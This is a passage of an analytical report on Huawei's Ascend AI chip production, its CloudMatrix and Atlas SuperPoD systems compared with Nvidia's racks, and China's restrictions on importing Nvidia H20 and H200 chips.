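|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
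| 910C | stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 331,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei will produce a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

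The two studies give similar estimates of how many chips Chinese HBM can support: 240,000 in one and 250,000 to 300,000 in the other. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling and expected the stockpile to run out sooner, but the main difference is that they did not expect the 950PR. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale. They may be right about decode, but Huawei found a use for the slower memory by building a separate chip for prefill.

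Huawei's output is also growing more slowly in computing power than in units. Patel and colleagues split the 2025 output into 653,000 910Cs and about 150,000 910Bs. If a 910B has half the speed of a 910C, that comes to roughly 560,000 H100-equivalents. On that basis, Huawei's output in 2026 rises by 87 per cent in chips but only 57 per cent in computing power.

### Why memory stops being the main limit by 2028

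Once the stockpile is gone, and without smuggling, Huawei can make only as many HBM-based chips as CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, can supply with memory. Epoch AI estimates that such chips would amount to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028. To see why the share stays so low while Chinese memory production soars, it splits Nvidia's lead into two factors. One is how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and the other is how much more computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

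- in 2026, 73 × 2.7, or a lead of nearly 200 times
- in 2028, 11 × 9, or a lead of about 100 times

The memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its size because CXMT and XMC will make far more HBM and waste less of it. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which cancels most of that gain. Nvidia is moving to denser processes and may also trim the memory on its 2028 chip to save HBM. Huawei, by contrast, is adding memory faster than speed. The 960 is twice as fast as the 950DT but has three times as much memory as the 96 GB version that Epoch AI expects to ship in 2026, so each gigabyte will support a third less arithmetic.

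Huawei could put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more logic silicon for every gigabyte, and its poorer process makes that silicon expensive. Xu's roadmap has the Ascend 970 reaching four times the speed of the 950 by the end of 2028. SMIC's next process will probably fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area. If the rest of the speedup had to come from extra silicon, the 970 would need 3.3 times as much as the 950, or nearly 2,700 mm², which is more than three dies of the maximum size. Better circuit design may reduce that area. Huawei would still have to assemble bigger packages, and each failure would waste more good silicon and memory. If all goes to plan, the 970 will be close by late 2028 to the B200 that Nvidia introduced in late 2024.

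Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the right measure for decode. By that measure, its output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. Epoch AI finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output of computing power would rise to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

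### Huawei Connect and the supply of chips since

Huawei moved up the launch of its next generation of chips at its annual conference, Huawei Connect, on September 17, 2026. David Wang, another of its rotating chairmen, said that the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Xu had promised the 960 for the fourth quarter. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, points out that Huawei set an earlier deadline while admitting that it couldn't meet demand.

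An earlier launch would not necessarily provide more computing power. The memory in 240,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs. Each 960DT would be twice as fast as a 950DT, so together they would have two thirds of the computing power of the chips they replaced. That may be worthwhile for training, where fewer, stronger chips are easier to use, but it doesn't relieve the shortage.

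In a question-and-answer session at the conference, Xu said that Huawei could supply only what it could produce and that there were not very many 950PRs on the market, according to 凤凰网's transcript, *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Customers were still testing 950DT systems, he said, and volume supply would begin around the end of the year or early in 2027. He expected the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's perhaps later. With supply short, Huawei raised its quoted price for a 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

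Xu also said that, on the data Huawei could collect, Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, though in 虎嗅网's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026) he said only that it "should" have. The claim is plausible, since Nvidia can barely sell in China and ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described Chinese chipmakers overtaking it there as early as June. But Xu conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, and sales figures are bound to miss many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

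There is little evidence of 950DT deliveries. Huawei planned to open a cloud service running on the 950 in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that the first computing cluster built from 950DTs started work in mid-November, for foreign customers. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 cards at September's prices, even if all the money went on cards. The orders are far larger. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half the 950DTs in Epoch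 AI's estimate for 2026.

The smaller Chinese designers, which had sold about a million chips between them by early 2026, will also take a larger share of Chinese-made memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others expand, so Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM would grow somewhat more slowly than national production.

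### LogicFolding, the bet for 2030

Because SMIC can't print much smaller transistors without better lithography machines, Huawei plans to build upwards. Its technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two or more layers of logic and bonds them together, so the same area holds more transistors. Some signals can then travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the whole die, which saves time and power.

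Huawei is trying the technique on phone processors first. For its 2026 Kirin chip it reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, 41 per cent lower power use and a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed. The first Ascend chip to use the technique, the 990, is due in 2030. Huawei wants its chips in 2031 to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process while still using 5-nanometre-class transistors.

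Two-layer stacking is much easier to start with a phone processor than with an AI chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Kirin die with a yield of 70 per cent, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. If both layers have to work, 49 per cent of two-layer stacks will be good, before any failures in bonding. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die would yield 12 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent of two-layer stacks would be good. Huawei can avoid some of that loss by testing dies before it bonds them, or by folding smaller ones. Heat may be harder to deal with, since an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor.

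The plan does suit China's strengths. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds layers this way in its storage chips. US controls don't cover most of the bonding machines, and Chinese companies seem to be buying them. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of the year.

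Even so, Nvidia will probably stack logic in 2028, two years before Huawei, and on a much denser process. In the contest models, LogicFolding is the risky project a laggard takes on because the safe one can't close the gap. The safe project here is packing more ordinary dies into each Ascend, which will make the chip faster every year but leave it about as far behind Nvidia's.

### Which increases Huawei chose

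The growth of 2025 is weak evidence of escalation. Huawei raised output from 507,000 chips to about 800,000 largely with TSMC dies and Korean memory that it had already bought and had every reason to use. Huawei did choose to buy that stockpile, but the purchase mainly allowed it to keep producing after a cut-off it could foresee. The 430,000 910Cs of 2026 are weak evidence for the same reason.

In the rest of the 2026 estimate, chips with foreign HBM fall from about 800,000 to 510,000, while chips with memory that could be Chinese rise from almost none to 990,000. About 290,000 of those replace chips Huawei could no longer make. The other 700,000 are additional chips, which Huawei can make because it redesigned its chip around the memory available in China and CXMT began converting its factories to HBM.

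That conclusion depends heavily on chips that Huawei may not have delivered. If the 950DT slips entirely into 2027, 2026 output drops to 1.18 million chips, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents, which is still well above 2025. But the estimate's figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a report of Huawei's plans, and Xu's remark in September suggests a smaller number. If the 950DT slips and Huawei also makes only half of those 950PRs, its output will be about 805,000 chips, the same as in 2025, with slightly less computing power.

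Spending on factories is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on how many chips come out this year. Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27 per cent more than the year before, according to Patel and colleagues. It had bought almost none in 2022, when the broad US controls began, but two years later it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion, and a state investment fund has put $2 billion into CXMT. Huawei and the state chose to spend all of this money after the setback.

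It is harder to say whether Huawei is giving anything up by expanding, because a company that can sell every chip it makes, at rising prices, has an ordinary commercial reason to make more. The sacrifice falls mostly on the customers who pay for weaker chips and on the state, which helps finance the factories. Xu defended this sacrifice at the conference, arguing that a less advanced chip with an assured supply is better than depending on someone else's permission to buy. That is a reason to pay more for domestic production even when better chips are on sale. But the extra cost of the Ascend programme is a choice only to the extent that Chinese buyers could have bought Nvidia's chips instead.

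## CloudMatrix 384 and the SuperPoDs: joining many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by joining hundreds of them so tightly that software can use them almost as one machine. Xu says Huawei began work on UnifiedBus, the network that connects them, in 2019 because it had no access to the most advanced manufacturing processes and decided to focus on connecting more chips instead. Customers began receiving the first large system, usually known as CloudMatrix 384, in March 2025. It has more computing power than the competing Nvidia rack but uses nearly four times as much electricity.

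### Why many weak chips don't equal a few strong ones

A model that is too big or too slow for one chip has to run on several. One common method, tensor parallelism, splits each layer of the model across the chips. Each chip then has only a partial result, so the chips must combine their results before the next layer can start, and they sit idle until the last one arrives. Three weak chips may do as much arithmetic as one chip that is three times as fast, but they also have to spend time exchanging results.

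Suppose the arithmetic for a job takes a strong chip 120 milliseconds and a weak one 360, and each chip in a group adds 1 millisecond to the time spent exchanging results. Four strong chips take 34 milliseconds, 30 for the arithmetic and 4 for the exchange. Twelve weak chips have the same total arithmetic speed but take 42. Doubling the group to 24 only cuts the time to 39, because the longer exchange uses up most of the saving, and with 36 chips the time rises to 46. The fastest group of weak chips has 19 and takes about 38 milliseconds, so no number of them can match the four strong ones.

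On a faster network, where each weak chip adds only half a millisecond, 24 of them finish in 27 milliseconds, well ahead of the four strong chips on the slower network. The company with the weaker chips therefore needs the better network, although real systems can lose less time waiting for data than in this example, because good software does some of the arithmetic while data is still on its way.

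### Inside CloudMatrix 384

The system fills 16 racks. Twelve hold the 384 Ascend 910C chips, 32 to a rack, and the other four hold only switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how data moves between chips. Each server contains eight Ascends, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Data leaving an Ascend goes to one of the server's own switch chips, then to a second layer of switches in the four switch racks, and then to the destination server.

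The second layer has seven groups of 16 switch chips, one group for each of the seven switch chips in a server. Each server switch has 16 upward links, one to each chip in its group, and a server's links can together carry everything its processors can send. Each second-layer switch has 48 ports, one for each of the 48 servers of eight Ascends. The network is therefore non-blocking, which means all 384 Ascends can send data to one another at full speed at the same time.

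At full speed, each chip can transfer about 0.4 terabytes per second in each direction. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within a server, and that data takes less than a microsecond longer to arrive. A chip can also read and write the memory of any other chip directly, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), a second paper on the system. A second network links one CloudMatrix to the next at about an eighth of the speed per chip, and a third network handles storage and outside traffic.

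The links between racks are optical, because copper can't carry such fast signals far. Epoch AI describes the links inside the racks as copper, but Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, another SemiAnalysis study, say that the system uses no copper. They may be counting different links, since the first hop, from an Ascend to a switch chip, stays inside the server. The system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, 18 for every Ascend, to turn electrical signals into light and back.

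Nvidia announced a similar system in 2022, which joined 256 H100s, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable, because it needed so many transceivers and two layers of switches. CloudMatrix also uses many transceivers and two layers of switches, on a larger scale.

### Nvidia's 72-chip rack

CloudMatrix competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips in a single rack with copper cables. Each chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others, more than twice as much as a 910C. Once data leaves the rack, the speed drops to 0.05 terabytes per second, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest exchanges inside, and its stronger chips let more of the work fit there.

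A 910C has a slower link than the Nvidia chip, but it also does much less arithmetic, so it has more bandwidth relative to its computing speed. It has about 0.5 terabytes per second of link bandwidth for every quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with Nvidia's 0.36. Huawei's network also connects five times as many chips.

The table gives SemiAnalysis's figures, as they appear in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

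| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (quadrillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power, including networking | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per trillion operations per second | 1.87 W | 0.81 W | 2.3 |

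### Serving DeepSeek-R1

The most detailed evidence of how CloudMatrix performs comes from the people who built it. Zuo and colleagues work for Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI company that helped write the software. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on the system and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 specialized sub-networks, or experts, and the model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only eight of them. Expert parallelism spreads the experts over many chips. Each chip then has fewer experts to read from its memory, which helps a chip with limited speed and bandwidth. But tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results have to come back. Slow links between servers limit how widely an ordinary cluster can spread the experts,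 while CloudMatrix's links between servers are almost as fast as those within them. Zuo and colleagues say that the first design predates the wide adoption of such models, so the fit was partly luck.

The test used 256 of the 384 chips. Six groups of 16 handled prefill, and one group of 160 handled decode. Each 910C has two dies, so the decode group had 320, and each die held one expert. These comprised 256 different experts, 32 extra copies to even out the load, and 32 copies of an expert that every token uses. DeepSeek's own service on Nvidia H800s spread decode over 144 chips. Zuo and colleagues converted the model's numbers to 8-bit integers, which the 910C can process quickly, and found almost no loss of accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

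| System | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Prefill, per trillion operations | Decode, tokens per second per chip | Decode, per trillion operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H100 with SGLang, a program for running models | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| H800, DeepSeek's performance test | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

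The paper's measured prefill result is 5,655 tokens per second. The higher figure in its abstract, 6,688, is a projection for a system whose experts all have equal amounts of work.

A 910C processed about 90 per cent as many tokens as an H100 in both stages, with roughly three quarters of the peak 8-bit speed. Zuo and colleagues emphasize the results per unit of arithmetic, where CloudMatrix comes first in decode. This measure favours the 910C because decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has nearly as much as the H100. Per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, the 910C produced 607 tokens per second and the H100 about 648. Neither comparison is exact, because the H100 handled more requests at once in its test and took slightly longer over each token.

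The evidence for the network is stronger. Software can hide communication delays by alternating between two batches of requests, computing on one while exchanging data for the other. This raised decode speed by 6 to 9 per cent on CloudMatrix, whereas SGLang's developers reported a 35 per cent gain on a cluster of H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to CloudMatrix's faster network, which left less delay to hide.

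Generating tokens faster for each user reduced each chip's total output. In the main decode result, each token could take up to 50 milliseconds, so each user received about 20 tokens per second. When Zuo and colleagues tightened the limit to 30 milliseconds, output per chip fell to 974 tokens per second. At 15 milliseconds, it fell to 538, and each chip could serve only 8 requests at once instead of 96.

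The results are credible for a machine of the H100's generation, but they don't show how CloudMatrix compares with the GB200, the rack it was supposed to rival. The Nvidia figures also come from other people's publications rather than a side-by-side test.

### Power and price

The ratios in the SemiAnalysis table follow from its own measurements. Huawei's system draws 559 kilowatts, 3.9 times the 145 kilowatts of Nvidia's, and delivers 1.7 times the computing power, so it uses 2.3 times as much electricity per unit of computing power. The text of the study gives slightly worse ratios for Huawei, 4.1 and 2.5, without showing where they come from. The gap is smaller for decode, where Huawei's system uses 1.8 times as much electricity per unit of memory bandwidth.

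Including networking, each Ascend chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, less than the roughly 2 kilowatts for each Nvidia chip. CloudMatrix uses more power in total because it needs over five times as many chips. It also needs much more floor space because each rack provides about a tenth as much computing power.

The difference adds up as Huawei sells more systems. It had deployed more than 300 by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of the thousand had 384 chips and ran at full power, they would draw about 560 megawatts. The same computing power from GB200 racks would take about 240. (The yearly electricity bill comes later, with the other costs.)

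Epoch AI found no authoritative price even for a single 950DT, so it assumes about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the 1,024 chips in an Ascend system would cost about $20.5 million, and the 72 in a B300 rack about $2.9 million. Huawei's customer would pay about seven times as much for chips with 2.1 times the 4-bit computing power. Racks, switches and transceivers cost extra, and Huawei's larger system needs more of them.

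### The Atlas 950 and its shared links

CloudMatrix's successor was supposed to have more than 20 times as many chips. Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD in September 2025 as a system of up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods.

A system of that size can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other. Connecting every pair directly would take 33.5 million cables. A non-blocking network like CloudMatrix's would need more layers of switches, with enough optical links at each layer to carry everything the chips could send. Huawei instead provides plenty of bandwidth between neighbouring chips and less between distant ones, which share the links between racks and pods.

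*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the Huawei paper that sets out this design, makes a good case for it with an analysis of the data that chips exchange while training one of Huawei's large mixture-of-experts models. Splitting layers and long texts among chips produced 97 per cent of the traffic, most of which can stay within a small group of neighbours. Exchanges between separate copies of the model, which may be far apart, produced just over 1 per cent. In the proposed network, cables about a metre long therefore make up 87 per cent of the total, and optical cables of 100 metres or more only 6 per cent. By the paper's own evaluation, the design needs 93 per cent fewer optical modules than a non-blocking network and trains models at most 7 per cent more slowly.

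That result may not carry over to serving a model whose experts are spread across thousands of chips. A token may need an expert in any pod, so the shared links will be congested unless the software places the experts carefully.

Huawei's bandwidth figures don't show how bad that congestion would be. Xu says each 950DT has 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 in each direction. Multiplying 2 by the system's 8,192 chips gives about 16,000 terabytes per second, the total Huawei advertises. This is how much data all the chips together can send and receive, regardless of how far it travels. Suppose, for illustration, that the links out of a pod could carry a quarter of what its chips can send. One chip sending alone to another pod might still get its full 1 terabyte per second, but if all 1,024 chips in the pod sent data to other pods at once, each would get 0.25.

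Engineers measure this by bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other half. Huawei publishes neither that figure nor the bandwidth between pairs of chips. All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send at full speed at once, so its bandwidth figure per chip holds even when every chip is sending. Xu's claim that the Atlas 950 has 62 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's next rack compares totals that measure different things. His figure for computing power is more informative. He says the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times as much as that rack, so seven of those racks would match Huawei's 160 cabinets.

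### What has reached customers

The Atlas 950 systems in use appear to be much smaller than the one Xu announced. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Huawei exhibited a machine with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, linked electrically within cabinets and optically between them (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). Huawei's Ascend 950 cloud service also runs on 1,024-chip clusters, according to TechNode.

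Huawei was still quoting a maximum of 8,192 chips earlier in the year, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*. But Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026), on the September launch of the next generation, gives the previous maximum as 1,024. The 8,192-chip version is due by the end of 2026 and seems for now to be a design limit, not a product in use.

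The next generation has also shrunk, at least for its launch. Xu had promised an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E that Huawei (2026) presented in September has up to 4,096. The 960E may be a separate product, with the larger one still to come. Because the Ascend 960 chip is twice as fast as the 950, the 960E would match the full-size Atlas 950's rated speed with half as many chips.

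A smaller system may lose little. The largest group in the DeepSeek-R1 test had 160 chips, and the heaviest training traffic stays among a few dozen, so both would fit easily within 1,024 chips. Public evidence doesn't show how well even a system of that size works. Epoch AI considers the results from real use insufficient to show that large systems make up for weaker chips. A year before the chips for the 8,192-chip system were due, Xu projected that it would train models 17 times as fast as CloudMatrix, using 21 times as many chips.

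### Plentiful electricity, scarce chips

The case for the approach is that it uses China's strengths in power generation and network equipment to make up for its shortage of advanced chips. Patel and colleagues point out that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid contains, and argue that silicon, not power, limits its AI industry. Chinese customers also had little reason to care about the better efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, since American rules kept them from buying it, though they might have avoided the extra electricity use by renting Nvidia chips abroad.

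Google and Nvidia are also pursuing very large systems, so building them is not a sign of desperation. Google joins up to 9,216 of its own AI chips, although in a different kind of network, and Nvidia plans a 576-chip system for 2028. Huawei's lead in size could shrink even if its engineering is sound.

A system with more parts fails more often. According to 陶, failures interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 Nvidia chips 419 times in 54 days. Liao and colleagues use five years as an example of a network link's average life. If CloudMatrix's 6,912 transceivers lasted that long on average, one would fail about every six hours. Huawei's remedies include a spare chip in every rack of 64 and software that redirects data within a fraction of a microsecond. Xu claims that Huawei has made optical links 100 times more reliable.

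The 960E reduces the number of parts that can fail. Its optical units convert signals to light a few centimetres from the chip. Each carries much more data than an ordinary transceiver, so by Huawei's count 5,500 of them replace 48,000 transceivers. Huawei says this doubles the time between faults and saves 550 kilowatts, nearly as much as a whole CloudMatrix uses. It also claims 99.8 per cent availability, which would still mean about 17 hours out of service a year.

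Software may matter more than any of this. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's programmers have less mature tools and a harder task, because the chips share network links and programmers must also decide which work goes on which chips. A poor choice could waste much of the system's computing power.

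The most serious objection is that large systems use up the parts Huawei is shortest of. A CloudMatrix contains 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, against 576 in Nvidia's rack, which is more than three times as many per unit of computing power. The Korean stacks in the 910C are smaller, so the difference in gigabytes per unit of computing power is about twofold. The extra memory is useful for decode, but for training it is mostly overhead from using weak chips. In terms of the contest models, a better network lowers the laggard's cost per unit of useful effort, which makes further spending more worthwhile, but it doesn't supply any more chips.

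The largest system Xu announced, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, would join 64 full-size SuperPoDs and contain more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs. It is also due at the end of 2026, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of those chips that year.

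## Refused Nvidia chips and orders to buy domestic ones

Chinese companies could have relieved the shortage with Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell them, but Chinese officials let very few of those chips in. In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). An H200 has more memory than an H100 and does arithmetic at the same speed, so the stockpile had about two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to make that year.

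The only step a Chinese authority announced openly was a summons to Nvidia in July 2025, and none of the known restrictions is a published ban. Journalists learned of the other steps from unnamed sources, so the exact wording and scope of these steps are often uncertain.

| Date | Measure | Form |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Nvidia must explain alleged security flaws in the H20 | Public summons |
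| August 2025 | Companies should avoid the H20, above all for government work | Reported guidance |
| August 2025 | Data centres should buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers | Reported guidance |
| September 2025 | Large technology companies must cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D | Reported instruction |
| October 2025 | Inspectors check chip shipments at major ports | Customs practice |
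| November 2025 | New state-funded data centres must use only domestic AI chips | Reported guidance |
| January 2026 | H200s may not enter, and companies should buy them only if necessary | Customs practice and reported guidance |
| July 2026 | Companies may buy limited numbers of H200s for training | Reported guidance |
| August 2026 | Companies should keep most of their H200s outside the mainland | Reported guidance |

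### From a summons to a purchasing rule

The restrictions began with the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. About two weeks after the US government allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor" risks in the chip. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking functions, and that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as already mature. It cited China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, and asked for supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone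 a way to access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

The summons did not ban purchases of the H20, but over the next few weeks officials privately discouraged them in notices to a range of companies. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the notices were firmest about government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. That emphasis is consistent with a real worry about security. In the same month, data-centre operators were also told to buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. Security explains this instruction less easily, because a data centre that bought the other half from Nvidia would still be at risk if those chips had backdoors.

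In September the regulator went further and told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this chip for workstations (powerful desktop computers) and kept it below the US limits, but buyers could also use it for AI. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Early reports overstated the instruction's scope. The *Financial Times* first wrote that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

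Until October, customs officers had done little to stop chips from entering as long as the importer paid the duties. That month the government sent officers to major ports to look for H20s and RTX Pro 6000Ds, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports, FT reports*. They later began checking for smuggled chips that US rules prohibit. The Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* reported that at least $1 billion worth of top Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China and sold there in the three months from May. Many companies had been getting better chips than the H20 this way, so a serious crackdown would have hurt them more than losing the H20.

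The November 2025 guidance comes closest to a purchasing mandate. Two people told Reuters that it required new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed and cancel plans to buy more. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The threshold limited waste, because changing a project's design is cheaper at an early stage than near completion. At least one developer, a private company in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia chips, suspended its project before breaking ground.

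The sources didn't know whether this guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces, and they didn't name the body that issued it. Chinese AI data centres have received more than $100 billion of state money since 2021, and most data centres have had some, so a nationwide rule would affect most new projects.

### The H200 from approval to stockpile

The H200 was harder to refuse because it was much better than anything Nvidia had been able to sell in China since 2023. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow exports. Within a month, Chinese officials had asked some companies to pause their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). In mid-January, customs authorities told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy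 the chip unless necessary. One person quoted in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* described the wording as "basically a ban for now", but thought it might change.

By then Chinese buyers had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock, according to TradingPedia (2026), which repeats figures from Reuters.

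Later in January officials partly relented and gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, though they were still deciding on the conditions. One source told Reuters that the terms were too restrictive and that the companies were not yet turning the approvals into orders, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent*.

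American conditions also held up the sales. In early February Nvidia had still not accepted a US requirement to check who would use the chips, meant to keep them from the Chinese military, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). By May the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including the retailer JD.com, the electronics companies Lenovo and Foxconn, and the three internet companies, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial", Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

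From the summer, the Chinese limits mattered more. The technology publication *The Information* reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could get permission to buy some H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running finished models. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what the US government allowed them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland. The companies could ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, and that is probably why so many ended up there.

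By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and small numbers of other chips had arrived through intermediaries. The figure of 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At January's price that would be about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. Kessler had called earlier shipments trivial. Nvidia or its partners may have moved chips to Hong Kong before completing the sales, but Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked about the stockpile. The evidence that Chinese officials were blocking large imports is stronger than the evidence for the 600,000 figure.

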